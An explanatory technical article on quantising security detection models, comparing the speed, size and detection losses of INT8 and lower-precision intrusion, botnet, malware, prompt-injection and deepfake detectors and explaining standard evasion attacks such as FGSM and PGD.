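# Quantising security detection models: speed, accuracy and resistance to evasion

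## The basics of quantised detectors and evasion attacks

A security detector is a program that gives each incoming item (a network connection, a file, a prompt, a video frame) a score and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. Many recent detectors are learned models, often neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of stored numbers. Quantisation stores those numbers, and often computes with them, in fewer bits, usually as 8-bit or 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32, or full precision). The quantised detector needs less memory and tends to run faster on cheap hardware, but its scores differ slightly from the original's. It is not obvious in advance whether these differences help or hinder an attacker trying to get something harmful past the detector.

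### The detectors and their deadlines

A network intrusion detection system looks for attacks in traffic. It often classifies whole flows. A flow is the set of packets that pass between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol. The time available for each verdict depends on where the detector runs. *FSNIC* (O'Cuill, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a quantised detector inside a programmable network card, where its verdict determines whether the card forwards a packet, drops it, marks it or hands it to the host computer. Each verdict takes 6 nanoseconds in simulation, but the detector has not yet been tested on live traffic. For a monitoring program on an ordinary processor, *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets a limit of 100 microseconds per flow, or 10,000 flows a second on one core.

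The protected equipment sometimes sets the deadline for detection. Electrical substations exchange control messages under a 4-millisecond limit, and *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses that limit to decide which detectors are fit to deploy. A small neural network needed 0.039 ms per message. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, needed 21.8 ms and so exceeded the limit, partly because its software library adds overhead to every call. Cameras, sensors and other small connected devices are short of memory and power as well as time, and Wasswa, Abbass and Lynar (2025) give this as their reason for quantising a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked devices) in *A Quantized VAE-MLP Botnet Detection Model*.

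Malware classifiers judge files, and a scanner that checks each file as the user opens it delays the opening by its running time. Prompt-injection filters check text before it reaches a large language model, looking for passages that try to override the model's instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such filter, Meta's PromptGuard 2, takes 92.4 ms per check in its larger version and 19.3 ms in its smaller version, on a data-centre graphics processor with 512 tokens of text. An agent that reads dozens of web pages incurs that delay for each one. Long inputs increase the delay. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the PIGuard filter averaged about 0.03 seconds on five datasets and 1.1 seconds on a sixth with long prompts.

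Deepfake detectors look for synthetic or altered faces in images and video. *DeFakeQ* (2026) describes a quantised detector that runs on Android phones in 25 ms per frame on average and at most 50 ms per image. Video at 30 frames a second allows 33 ms per frame, so the detector is fast enough on average but too slow in the worst cases.

### Rounding a number to a grid

Quantisation replaces a real number x with an integer q. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) gives the standard formula, here with s for the step size:

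q = round(x / s) + z

To get an approximation of the original number back, the software inverts it:

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The step size s (also called the scale) is the distance between neighbouring values that the quantised number can take. The zero-point z is the integer that represents exactly zero. In symmetric quantisation, z is 0, so it can be omitted.

Suppose a layer's weights run from −1.27 to 1.27, and one of them is 0.374. Symmetric INT8 uses the integers from −127 to 127, so the step is 1.27 / 127 = 0.01. Symmetric INT4 uses −7 to 7, so the step is 1.27 / 7, or about 0.181.

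| | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.01 | about 0.181 |
| 0.374 divided by the step | 37.4 | about 2.06 |
| Stored integer | 37 | 2 |
| Recovered value | 0.37 | about 0.363 |
| Error for this weight | 0.004 | about 0.011 |
| Largest possible rounding error | 0.005 | about 0.091 |

The largest possible rounding error is half a step. This weight has a small error in INT4 because it happens to lie near a grid value. INT4 rounds every weight between about 0.272 and 0.454 to 0.363, including 0.45.

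A non-zero z is useful when the values do not centre on zero. Suppose the values run from −0.5 to 2.05 and the integers run from 0 to 255. The step is again 0.01, and z is 50. The value 0.374 becomes 37 + 50 = 87, which converts back to 0.37.

Quantisation clips values outside the chosen range to its nearest end. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) explains that a wider range reduces clipping but needs a larger step, which increases rounding error. A single outlier can make the step too large for the other weights in a layer. In an example from Vulkan's *Quantization Strategies*, a guide for graphics programmers, 99.9% of the weights lie between −1 and 1 and a single one is at 50. An INT8 grid reaching 50 has a step of about 0.39, so nearly all the weights share just seven distinct values.

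### Kinds of quantisation

Weight-only quantisation rounds the stored weights but not the values the model computes from each input. The usual 4-bit version stores two weights in each byte. The processor converts them to a wider format as it loads them, so the speed gain comes from moving fewer bytes.

Weight-and-activation quantisation also rounds the activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. The processor can then multiply integers directly. In the symmetric case, as Nagel and colleagues show, both step sizes come out of the sum:

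Σ ŵ · x̂ = s_w · s_x · Σ q_w · q_x

Here s_w and s_x are the step sizes of weights and activations, and q_w and q_x are the stored integers. The hardware adds the integer products in 32 bits to avoid overflow, rescales the total once, and rounds it again for the next layer.

Whether a detector rounds its weights or its activations affects evasion as well as speed. Rounded weights are fixed constants, so the score still changes gradually as the input changes, whereas rounded activations make it change in steps.

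Weights are fixed before the model runs, but activations depend on the input, so their step sizes can be set either in advance or during each run. In static quantisation, the engineer runs a small set of sample inputs, called a calibration set, through the model and fixes the step sizes from the resulting activations. Nagel and colleagues find that 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are usually enough. In dynamic quantisation, the software calculates the range during each run, which removes the need for a calibration set but adds computation. If a detector's calibration set holds only ordinary traffic, activations that an attack drives outside the ordinary range are clipped to its edge, which may remove part of what distinguished the attack.

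Post-training quantisation converts a finished model without retraining it. Vulkan uses the term only for static quantisation, but dynamic quantisation needs no retraining either. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding while the model learns, so the weights adapt to it. It needs labelled data and a full training set-up. According to Nagel and colleagues, post-training quantisation is usually enough at 8 bits, while quantisation-aware training is worth the extra work at 4 bits and below. O'Cuill and colleagues used quantisation-aware training for their network-card detector, which has 1-bit inputs and 2-bit activations.

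### Training through a rounding step

Neural networks learn by using gradients. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, a measure of the model's error, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding breaks this method because a tiny change in a weight, such as 0.374, usually leaves the stored integer, here 37, unchanged. The gradient of the rounded value is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it does not exist at the points where the integer jumps.

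The straight-through estimator is the usual way round the problem. On the forward pass the model rounds as it will in use. On the backward pass the program treats rounding as if it did nothing, and sets

∂ round(y) / ∂y = 1

The gradient stays at zero for values that the range has clipped. In the procedure that *PARQ* (2025) describes, the program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight, computes the gradient at the rounded weight, and applies the update to the copy. Without the copy, rounding would erase any update too small to change the rounded weight. Suppose the copy starts at 0.374 and each update lowers it by 0.002. The INT8 value stays at 0.37 for the first four updates, then drops to 0.36 when the fifth brings the copy to 0.364.

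The estimator's gradient does not match the quantiser's actual step function, and the mismatch grows with the quantisation step size. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes noisy, biased updates and unstable training to this mismatch, especially at very low bit-widths. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) acknowledges that there is still little theory explaining why the method works as well as it does.

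### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The alarm threshold is the score above which a detector raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, and the detection rate (also called recall, or the true-positive rate) is the share of malicious inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Accuracy combines the detection rate and the false-positive rate into one number, so similar accuracies can correspond to very different error rates. O'Cuill and colleagues report accuracies of 97.68% and 96.40% on two public traffic datasets. The detection rate is 98.51% on the first and 92.86% on the second, while the false-positive rates are about 3% and 0.06%. On a link that carries 10,000 mostly benign flows a second, a 3% false-positive rate would mean some 300 false alarms every second.

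The usual remedy is to fix the false-positive rate first, by setting the threshold so that, say, 1% of benign samples raise an alarm, and then to report the detection rate at that threshold. This can reveal large differences between models with similar scores for the area under the curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds. On Meta's private English benchmark, the first version of the PromptGuard filter scored 0.987 on that measure and the larger PromptGuard 2 scored 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5%.

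*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trains a malware classifier made of decision trees that detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, but notes that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%. They need such a low rate because harmless inputs are far more common than malicious ones, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) points out for prompts. At the classifier's rates, a scanner that handles a million benign files and a thousand malicious ones a day would raise 10,000 false alarms and about 945 real ones. Measuring low false-positive rates also requires a large test set. With 1,000 benign samples, a rate of 0.1% means one misclassified file; the *EMBER2024* test set has 303,000 benign samples.

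Quantisation affects these figures because it changes the detector's scores. A threshold that gave a rate of 0.1% on the full-precision model may give a different rate on the quantised one. Very coarse outputs also leave few thresholds to choose from, because a detector with a 2-bit output can produce at most four different scores.

### Evasion attacks and how to measure them

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that the detector accepts it as harmless but it still does harm. Formally, the attacker adds a change δ to an input x and tries to push the score of x + δ below the detection threshold. A test has to limit δ, since an attacker with no limit could swap the malware for a harmless file. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and it usually caps the change to any single number in the input. For images, a budget of 8/255 means that no colour value can change by more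 than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. It can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested a small full-precision image classifier in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*. It correctly classified 92.15% of unaltered images, but 0.00% of attacked images at a budget of 8/255. The same type of network, trained on attacked images, correctly classified 77.06% of unaltered images and 46.43% of attacked ones. For a security detector, the closest equivalent is the detection rate on altered malicious inputs at a fixed threshold, because attackers don't need to disguise harmless files.

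Two attacks recur throughout the literature, and both use the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x, where y is the correct label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes a single move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Raising the loss on a malicious input makes it look more benign to the detector. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves by the whole budget. These small changes add up across features. If a detector's score is a weighted sum of 100 features and the weights average 0.3 in absolute value, a budget of 0.05 lowers the score by 0.05 × 100 × 0.3 = 1.5.

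Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller portions and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the length of one move, and Π brings the result back within ε of the original input if it falls outside. The number in a label such as PGD-20 is the number of moves. PGD usually finds evading inputs that FGSM misses, because the best direction changes as the input changes and PGD recalculates it at each move. Both methods need a useful gradient. A model that rounds its activations may not provide one even where evading inputs exist, which is called gradient masking.

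### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack, such as FGSM or PGD, uses the model's own gradients. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) assume such an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has the training data, features, learning algorithm and model. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but less so when the detector's maker publishes its weights, as Meta does with PromptGuard 2.

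A score-based attack uses only the scores that the detector returns. The attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time slightly and observing how the score changes. With the malware features of Joyce and colleagues, a vector of 2,568 numbers, a single estimate needs more than 2,500 queries. Some papers call these attacks "gray-box", but others use that name for partial knowledge of the model's design, so "score-based" is clearer.

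A decision-based attack uses only the detector's final label. For example, someone who sends traffic through a filtering network card can learn little more than whether a packet arrived. The attacker might start with a heavily altered input that passes and move it back towards the original, checking at each step that it still passes.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an evading input on one model and uses it against another. The first model may be a surrogate, which the attacker trains on the target's outputs to imitate it. If the target is a quantised detector and its full-precision original is public, the attacker may use the original instead.

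Papers do not always label attacks reliably. Li and colleagues list AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, as their black-box test (one without access to the model's internals), but three of the four use gradients.

### A changed feature vector may match no real file

FGSM and PGD change the numbers that go into the model. For a photograph, those numbers are pixel values, and the attacker can save the result as an image file. Most security detectors instead use features that a program computes from a file or from traffic, and an attacker cannot edit those features directly.

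For each group of eight packets, the network-card detector computes features including the packet count and the total, minimum, mean and maximum length. Suppose the eight packets total 4,800 bytes, with a mean of 600. A gradient attack might follow the signs of the gradient and raise the total by 40 while lowering the mean by 40. No real traffic could match the result, because eight packets with a mean of 560 bytes total 4,480, not 4,840. An attacker can, however, pad one packet with 40 extra bytes, which raises the total to 4,840 and the mean to 605, and may also change the minimum or maximum. The packets must also stay within the network's size limit, and the attack they carry must still work at the destination.

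Programs are harder still. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study a component of a commercial antivirus product that analyses reports of what a program did when it ran in a sealed test environment. They point out that gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD often produce reports that no real program could generate, and that a valid edit to the program can change other features as a side effect. The edited malware must also keep its original function. They instead search only among edits that can be made to a real program.

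Text has a similar gap. A language-model filter turns each token into a list of numbers, and a small shift in that list usually corresponds to no token. The attacker therefore has to swap, split or insert characters and still leave an instruction that the target model will follow. Deepfake detectors are the exception because they take pixels as input, much as image classifiers do, so results from image classifiers apply to them more readily than to the other detectors.

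The perturbation budget fits security data badly. A doctored photograph should look like the original, but modified malware doesn't need to resemble its earlier version, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues observe that the total amount of change is only loosely constrained. A test with a small ε on feature vectors can therefore allow changes that no program could produce and rule out large changes that are easy for a malware author to make, such as adding a megabyte of padding.

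## Choosing a number format for speed without losing detections

An engineer who quantises a detector has to decide whether to round the activations as well as the weights, how many bits to keep, and whether to retrain. Timing the unquantised detector first is worthwhile, because the model may cause very little of the delay.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a detector spends 6 ms computing features from a flow and 4 ms running the model. Tripling the model's speed cuts its share to about 1.3 ms and the total from 10 ms to about 7.3 ms. The whole detector is then only 1.36 times faster, and even a model that took no time at all would leave the 6 ms of feature extraction. In general, if the model takes a fraction p of the total time and quantisation makes it k times faster, the detector as a whole speeds up by

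1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

In some detectors p is close to zero. In *A-THENA*, Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues (2026) timed seven conventional classifiers on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a small computer with 512 MB of memory. A program called CICFlowMeter took about 664 ms to compute 77 statistics from a flow of 30 packets. The classifiers then took between 0.84 and 25.2 ms. Tripling the speed of the slowest, a random forest, would save about 17 ms out of 689.

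*Intrusion Detection on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices with Hardware-Aware ML and DL* (Diab, Chehade and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on a Raspberry Pi 3 B+, which has the same type of processor core at a somewhat higher clock speed. Feature extraction took 0.93 ms and the models took 22 to 300 ms. The choice of features probably explains most of the difference. Diab and colleagues kept 47 features that a program can read or count from packet headers, and dropped those that were too slow to extract from live traffic.

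Their timings also suggest a delay that neither better features nor quantisation would remove. One of their models, built with the decision-tree library LightGBM, makes at most about 1,200 comparisons per verdict but takes 27 ms, or about 38 million clock cycles. Most of that time is probably overhead in the software that calls the model, so compiling the model to machine code may speed up such a detector far more than changing its number format.

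Waiting for packets also adds delay. Most of the conventional classifiers that Panopoulos and colleagues tested needed all 30 packets before they could give a confident verdict. O'Cuill and colleagues' network-card detector needs eight, after which the card stores the verdict and applies it to the rest of the flow. If the packets arrive 10 ms apart, the eighth arrives 70 ms after the first, so the model's 6 ns running time makes no practical difference to when the alarm goes off. It does affect how many flows the card can handle.

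### What to round, and to how many bits

If the model is the bottleneck, its size affects what is worth rounding. Weight-only quantisation, which only reduces memory traffic, can speed up a large model, such as the deepfake detectors of up to 615 MB that *DeFakeQ* covers. A network detector may occupy only 40 KB, which fits in a processor's fast cache, so fetching its weights takes little time. To speed it up, the engineer usually has to round the activations as well.

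INT8 is the natural first choice because many processors multiply 8-bit integers directly. Few ordinary processors multiply 4-bit integers directly, so going from 8 bits to 4 may halve the model's file size without making the detector faster. One-bit and two-bit formats are useful mainly on hardware designed for them.

### Retraining did worse in a botnet detector

Wasswa and colleagues compared post-training quantisation with quantisation-aware training on the same botnet detector. The detector's encoder, taken from a variational autoencoder (a type of neural network), condenses each traffic record into eight numbers, which a small neural network then classifies. Both quantised versions use INT8 for weights and activations.

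The first dataset, N-BaIoT, has 115 statistical features from nine commercial devices, with attack traffic from the Mirai and BashLite botnets. The second, CICIoT2022, covers 60 devices over 30 days, with 84 features and more than 3.2 million flows.

| Dataset and version | Accuracy | Recall | Size | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT, full precision | 99.80% | 99.49% | 431 KB | 23.9 µs |
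| N-BaIoT, post-training INT8 | 99.71% | 99.47% | 21 KB | 4.1 µs |
| N-BaIoT, quantisation-aware INT8 | 96.83% | 97.33% | 18 KB | 10.2 µs |
| CICIoT2022, full precision | 98.53% | 87.86% | 430 KB | 23.8 µs |
| CICIoT2022, post-training INT8 | 98.53% | 87.74% | 21 KB | 4.0 µs |
| CICIoT2022, quantisation-aware INT8 | 98.47% | 86.62% | 17 KB | 10.1 µs |

Post-training quantisation lowered recall by at most 0.12 percentage points, while quantisation-aware training lowered it by 2.16 points on the first dataset and 1.24 on the second. On CICIoT2022, quantisation-aware training lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points, so the loss in recall is easy to miss from accuracy alone.

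This is the opposite of what one would expect, because quantisation-aware training is meant to recover accuracy that rounding loses. Wasswa and colleagues suggest that simulated rounding disturbed the learning, and that the method compressed the model more aggressively. The second explanation is weak, because both versions use 8 bits and their files differ by only 3 or 4 KB. A simpler explanation is that the extra training may have made the model worse. The post-training version is the original model with its numbers rounded, whereas the quantisation-aware version was trained again, encoder included. The study reports one result per configuration, which is too few to separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs.

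The size and speed figures also need care. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 can make them four times smaller, but the files shrank by a factor of 20 to 25. Wasswa and colleagues converted the models quantised after training to TensorFlow Lite, a compact format for small devices, which probably removed information that a running detector doesn't need. The change of software may also explain part of the 5.9-fold speed-up. A full-precision model in TensorFlow Lite would have been the right comparison. For quantisation-aware training, they claim a threefold speed-up, but their timings give 2.35.

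The paper does not name the processor used for these timings, but the full-precision model could classify about 42,000 records a second on it. An engineer with a similar machine and a limit of 100 µs per flow would not need to quantise the model.

### One intrusion detector became slower

Panopoulos and colleagues applied post-training INT8 quantisation to five neural intrusion detectors. The detectors read raw packets, so they avoid the 664 ms of feature extraction. One is the team's own design, A-THENA, a small transformer (a network that compares every packet in a flow with the others) that also uses the packets' arrival times. The other four come from earlier work. The INT8 times below are the full-precision times divided by the reported speed-ups.

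| Detector | Full-precision time, 30 packets | Speed-up from INT8 | Implied INT8 time | Reduction in working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTransformer (transformer, over 1 million parameters) | 35.79 ms | 1.52× | 23.5 ms | 1.77× |
| eAtt (small convolutional network) | 1.39 ms | 1.43× | 0.97 ms | 1.08× |
| A-THENA (small transformer) | 1.42 ms | 1.37× | 1.04 ms | 1.00× |
| eGlo (small convolutional network) | 0.57 ms | 1.25× | 0.46 ms | 1.13× |
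| eRNN (recurrent network) | 20.12 ms | 0.86× | 23.4 ms | 1.04× |

Quantisation cut the number of bits fourfold, but no model ran close to four times as fast. The largest model improved the most in both speed and memory use. A-THENA's memory use did not fall. Panopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the software that runs it, LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), which reserves working memory that can exceed the size of the model itself.

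The recurrent detector, eRNN, slowed to 0.86 times its original speed. Panopoulos and colleagues suggest that standard post-training quantisation may handle recurrent computation inefficiently, but they did not measure the cause. Their suggestion is plausible because a recurrent network reads packets in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one. The processor therefore performs many small multiplications in sequence instead of a few large ones. Each step may also have to rescale its integers, and perhaps convert them to floating point and back for the nonlinear functions that control what the network remembers.

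Suppose multiplication takes 0.5 ms of one step and everything else takes 0.1 ms. INT8 halves the multiplication time to 0.25 ms, but the conversions add 0.35 ms. The step now takes 0.7 ms instead of 0.6 ms, and the total over 30 packets rises from 18 ms to 21 ms. In a large transformer, each conversion covers far more multiplication, so it adds relatively little time.

The study is less useful for judging detection losses. It plots A-THENA's INT8 performance in a chart and gives only speed and memory for the other four. INT8 could also increase delay. A-THENA adds packets until its confidence in one class reaches 0.95. On one dataset, IoTID20, raising that threshold to 0.98 or more left up to 33% of flows below it after all 30 packets. If rounding lowered the confidence slightly, the detector might have to wait for more packets, and waiting for even one would usually take longer than the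 0.4 ms that INT8 saves.

### Deepfake detectors and fine traces

The intrusion detectors above classify inputs that often differ greatly. Deepfake detectors depend on much fainter evidence, such as a slightly wrong texture or a seam where one face meets another. *DeFakeQ* reports much larger losses for these detectors.

The study quantised eleven detectors, seven of them general image networks and four built specifically for deepfakes. It used the FaceForensics++ dataset for training and calibration and tested on other datasets, which is harder than testing on held-out images from the same one. The figures labelled "accuracy" in its tables are areas under the curve (AUC), where 50% is no better than guessing. The table below gives results for one general network, Swin-Base, and one purpose-built detector, LSDA. BRECQ, AdaLog and FIMA-Q are general-purpose methods of post-training quantisation.

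| Version | Swin-Base, size | Swin-Base, AUC on DFD | LSDA, size | LSDA, AUC on CelebDF-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 334.8 MB | 86.5% | 253.2 MB | 86.7% |
| BRECQ | 73.7 MB | 51.5% | 58.2 MB | 54.0% |
| AdaLog | 33.5 MB | 55.8% | 27.9 MB | 58.0% |
| FIMA-Q | 26.8 MB | 60.9% | 22.8 MB | 59.8% |
| *DeFakeQ* | 31.8 MB | 77.1% | 26.6 MB | 78.9% |

With the general-purpose methods, both detectors performed close to chance. *DeFakeQ* attributes this to rounding, which erases the faint traces of forgery. Suppose an activation ranges from 0 to 6, and is 2.05 for a real face and 2.15 for a forged one. With 4 bits the step is 0.4, so both values round to 2.0. With 8 bits the step is about 0.024, and the two values stay four steps apart. The traces are also spread unevenly across the network, so using the same number of bits everywhere gives some layers too few and others more than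 they need.

That example suggests 8 bits might be enough, but the BRECQ version of Swin-Base performs at chance level even though, judging by file size, it keeps about 7 bits per weight. This is odd, since Nagel and colleagues found that 8-bit post-training quantisation is usually sufficient. Deepfake traces may be fragile enough to be lost at this precision, the activations may have had far fewer bits than the weights, or the general methods may have been poorly set up for the task. *DeFakeQ* doesn't include a plain INT8 conversion, which would decide between these explanations, so an engineer with a deepfake detector should still try one before anything more elaborate.

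The method that *DeFakeQ* proposes changes two things. It first gives each layer its own bit-width. Each layer gets an importance score S, the average over its weights of the weight's size multiplied by the strength of the input it acts on. The method then chooses bit-widths b to make the sum of

S · 2⁻ᵇ

over all layers as small as possible, while holding the average number of bits per weight below a limit. The factor 2⁻ᵇ is there because each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error. Take two equally large layers with scores of 10 and 1, and a limit of 6 bits on average. Giving both layers 6 bits yields 11/64, or about 0.17. Giving the important layer 8 bits and the other 4 yields 10/256 + 1/16, or about 0.10, so the uneven split is better.

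The second change is a round of fine-tuning. The program makes a copy of the quantised model in which a random subset of channels (the separate feature values within a layer) returns to full precision. It then adjusts the quantised model so that its internal features resemble those of the original detector. ViT-Base scored 78.1% on DFD when the program chose the channels at random, and 71.5% when the choice was fixed. It scored 62.4% with bit allocation alone, 64.4% with fine-tuning alone, and 54.9% with neither. The method needs few calibration images. It did best with 256 and slightly worse with 1,024.

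*DeFakeQ* describes the result as retaining up to 90% of the original performance. Swin-Base's score fell from 86.5 to 77.1, which is 89% of the original, but this percentage understates the loss because guessing already scores 50. The detector's advantage over guessing fell from 36.5 points to 27.1, a loss of about a quarter. The study gives no full-precision timing on the phone it used, so the speed-up there is unknown.

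### Tree-based detectors

INT8 speeds up neural networks because they spend most of their time multiplying, but it may not speed up decision trees, which do little multiplication. A tree compares one feature with a stored cut-off, takes the left or right branch, and repeats until it reaches a leaf with a score. XGBoost and LightGBM add up the scores of many such trees. Rounding the cut-offs and scores makes the file smaller, but comparing two 8-bit numbers is not necessarily faster than comparing two 32-bit ones.

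Rounding can also merge values that a tree must separate. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover packet lengths from 0 to 1,500 bytes, each step is about 5.9 bytes. Packets of 64 and 66 bytes then both round to level 11, and no cut-off can separate them.

By contrast, Khan, Barnawi and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Quantized XGBoost for Botnet Detection in Resource-Constrained IoT Networks*, report clear gains in speed. On the Bot-IoT dataset, their quantised model took 0.0201 seconds instead of 0.0604 and shrank from 1,128 KB to 305 KB, while accuracy stayed at 99.99%. On the CTU dataset, the time fell from 0.0151 to 0.0106 seconds and the size from 991 KB to 365 KB. Accuracy there fell from 99.91% to 99.72%, so the share of misclassified samples roughly tripled, from 0.09% to 0.28%.

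These results provide little evidence about low-precision arithmetic, because Khan and colleagues describe histogram binning. Before training, the program sorts each feature's values into a fixed number of bins, typically 256 to 1,024, and considers cut-offs only at the edges of bins. This makes training faster because there are fewer cut-offs to try, but it does not by itself make a finished tree smaller or quicker to run. The gains must therefore have some other source, such as different trees or a different file format. The timings also come from a Windows PC with a Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory, whereas the intended devices often have only kilobytes.

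Kuznetsov and Arnesano (2026), in *Lightweight Machine Learning Intrusion Detection for IoT/IIoT Networks*, did run their five models on such devices: an 8-bit Arduino Mega 2560 with 8 KB of working memory and a 32-bit ESP32-C3 with 400 KB. They timed each model 500 times. A decision tree five levels deep took 5.6 µs on the ESP32-C3. Their INT8 format reduced a LightGBM model to 73.85 KB, about a nineteenth of its original size. As in the botnet study, 8-bit storage accounts for only a factor of four, and the rest probably comes from a more compact file format.

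A model can be too large to store on a microcontroller, so compression is useful there whatever its effect on speed. Kuznetsov and Arnesano give no timings for full-precision trees on the same boards, so their results don't show how INT8 affects speed. They confirmed that the boards' predictions matched the original models' on two test inputs. That can catch a faulty conversion, but it is too small a test to show whether rounding changes one verdict in a thousand.

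### One- and two-bit networks in network hardware

The advantage of coarse formats is clearest on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. O'Cuill and colleagues built their network-card detector with LogicNets, a method that replaces a neural network's multiplications with tables of precomputed answers.

Each neuron in the detector receives only seven inputs. In the first layer each input is one bit, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. In later layers each input has two bits, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The design software can compute the neuron's output for every combination in advance and build the results into the chip as a table. This is possible only because the inputs have such low precision. With INT8 inputs there would be 2⁵⁶ combinations, about 70 quadrillion, and no chip could hold the table.

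The whole detector uses 846 of the chip's small lookup tables and no multiplier circuits or memory blocks. It produces a result in three clock cycles, or 6 ns at 500 MHz. O'Cuill and colleagues obtained that clock speed by synthesising the detection circuit on its own, so a complete network card may have to run slower.

O'Cuill and colleagues' comparison with earlier designs gives some idea of how much coarse formats reduce detection accuracy, though the designs differ in much besides precision. Three earlier binarised or similarly coarse detectors reached 82.1% to 92.0% accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 dataset, in 10.5 to 91 ns. O'Cuill and colleagues note that such networks are usually tested on data already converted to bits, a step that is hard to perform on live traffic. Larger convolutional detectors built with FINN, a toolkit for quantised networks on FPGAs, reached up to 99.8%. The fastest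 of these scored 99.77%, against 97.68% for the new detector, and so made about a tenth as many errors, but it took 6.68 µs, over a thousand times as long.

Numeric precision may not have been the main limit on accuracy. When O'Cuill and colleagues replaced features of single packets with features of eight-packet windows, accuracy rose from 86.92% to 97.68%, with a coarsely quantised network in both cases. They do not report results for a full-precision version, so we cannot tell whether a network with more bits would have caught the attacks that this one missed.

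### A smaller model instead

An alternative to quantising a detector to fit it onto a cheap device is to choose a smaller model and keep it in full precision. Among the raw-packet detectors, eTransformer takes about 23.5 ms per flow even in INT8, while A-THENA takes 1.42 ms in full precision. A-THENA is also more accurate on all three datasets that Panopoulos and colleagues used, with 100% against 91.59% on one of them.

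Diab and colleagues used a program to search for the most accurate model that needed no more than 300 KB of storage, 50 KB of working memory and 1.5 million operations per verdict. The best convolutional network sorted traffic into 15 classes with 96.73% accuracy and needed 190 KB, while LightGBM reached 95.25% and needed 75 KB. Even without quantisation, this LightGBM model was about the same size as Kuznetsov and Arnesano's INT8 LightGBM model, although the two studies used different data and classes.

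If the detector only has to tell attacks from benign traffic, the case for using the small tree model instead of quantising the network is even stronger. On this task, LightGBM needed 5 KB and reached 99.93%, while the network still needed 190 KB and reached 99.74%.

The tables in *DeFakeQ* allow a comparison of deepfake detectors that the paper does not make. DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base are small and large versions of the same image network, and ViT-Small is a closely related network of intermediate size.

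| Detector | Size | CelebDF-v1 | CelebDF-v2 | DFDC | DFDCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, quantised | 31.7 MB | 73.5% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny, full precision | 23.7 MB | 76.7% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| ViT-Small, quantised | 8.2 MB | 76.0% | 74.0% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

The small network in full precision takes less space than the large quantised one and has a higher AUC on all four datasets. It also has about a fourteenth as many weights, so it should need far fewer multiplications. Quantising the mid-sized network works better than quantising the large one, and the result is about as good as full-precision DeiT-Tiny in a third of the space.

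*DeFakeQ* reports poor results for other ways of shrinking a network. Pruning, which removes weights, gave Swin-Base an AUC of 59.1% on DFD at 133.9 MB. Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, gave an AUC of 49.0% at 230.2 MB. Since an ordinary DeiT-Tiny does far better at 23.7 MB, the poor results probably come more from how those methods were applied than from any limit on small models.

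It therefore makes sense to start with the smallest full-precision model that detects enough, quantise it to INT8 after training, and turn to mixed bit-widths or retraining only if INT8 loses detections. Those losses have to be checked on the processor that will run the detector, partly because some processors add their own INT8 errors.

### Formats, speeds and losses compared

All the losses below are for unaltered inputs. The studies used different data and measures, so the rows do not form a ranking.

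| Detector and format | Hardware | Speed | Measured or estimated | Detection lost against full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet network, post-training INT8 (Wasswa and colleagues) | Not named | 5.9× faster | Measured, but the software may also have changed | 0.02 and 0.12 points of recall |
| Same network, quantisation-aware INT8 (Wasswa and colleagues) | Not named | 2.35× faster | Measured, with the same caveat | 2.16 and 1.24 points of recall |
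| A-THENA, post-training INT8 (Panopoulos and colleagues) | Presumably Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 1.37× faster | Measured | Shown only in a chart |
| eTransformer, post-training INT8 (Panopoulos and colleagues) | Presumably Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 1.52× faster | Measured | Not given |
| eRNN, post-training INT8 (Panopoulos and colleagues) | Presumably Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W | 0.86× (slower) | Measured | Not given |
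| Deepfake detectors, mixed bit-widths (*DeFakeQ*) | Android phone | 25 ms per frame on average | Measured, without a full-precision timing | 7.8 to 9.4 points of AUC for three large networks on DFD |
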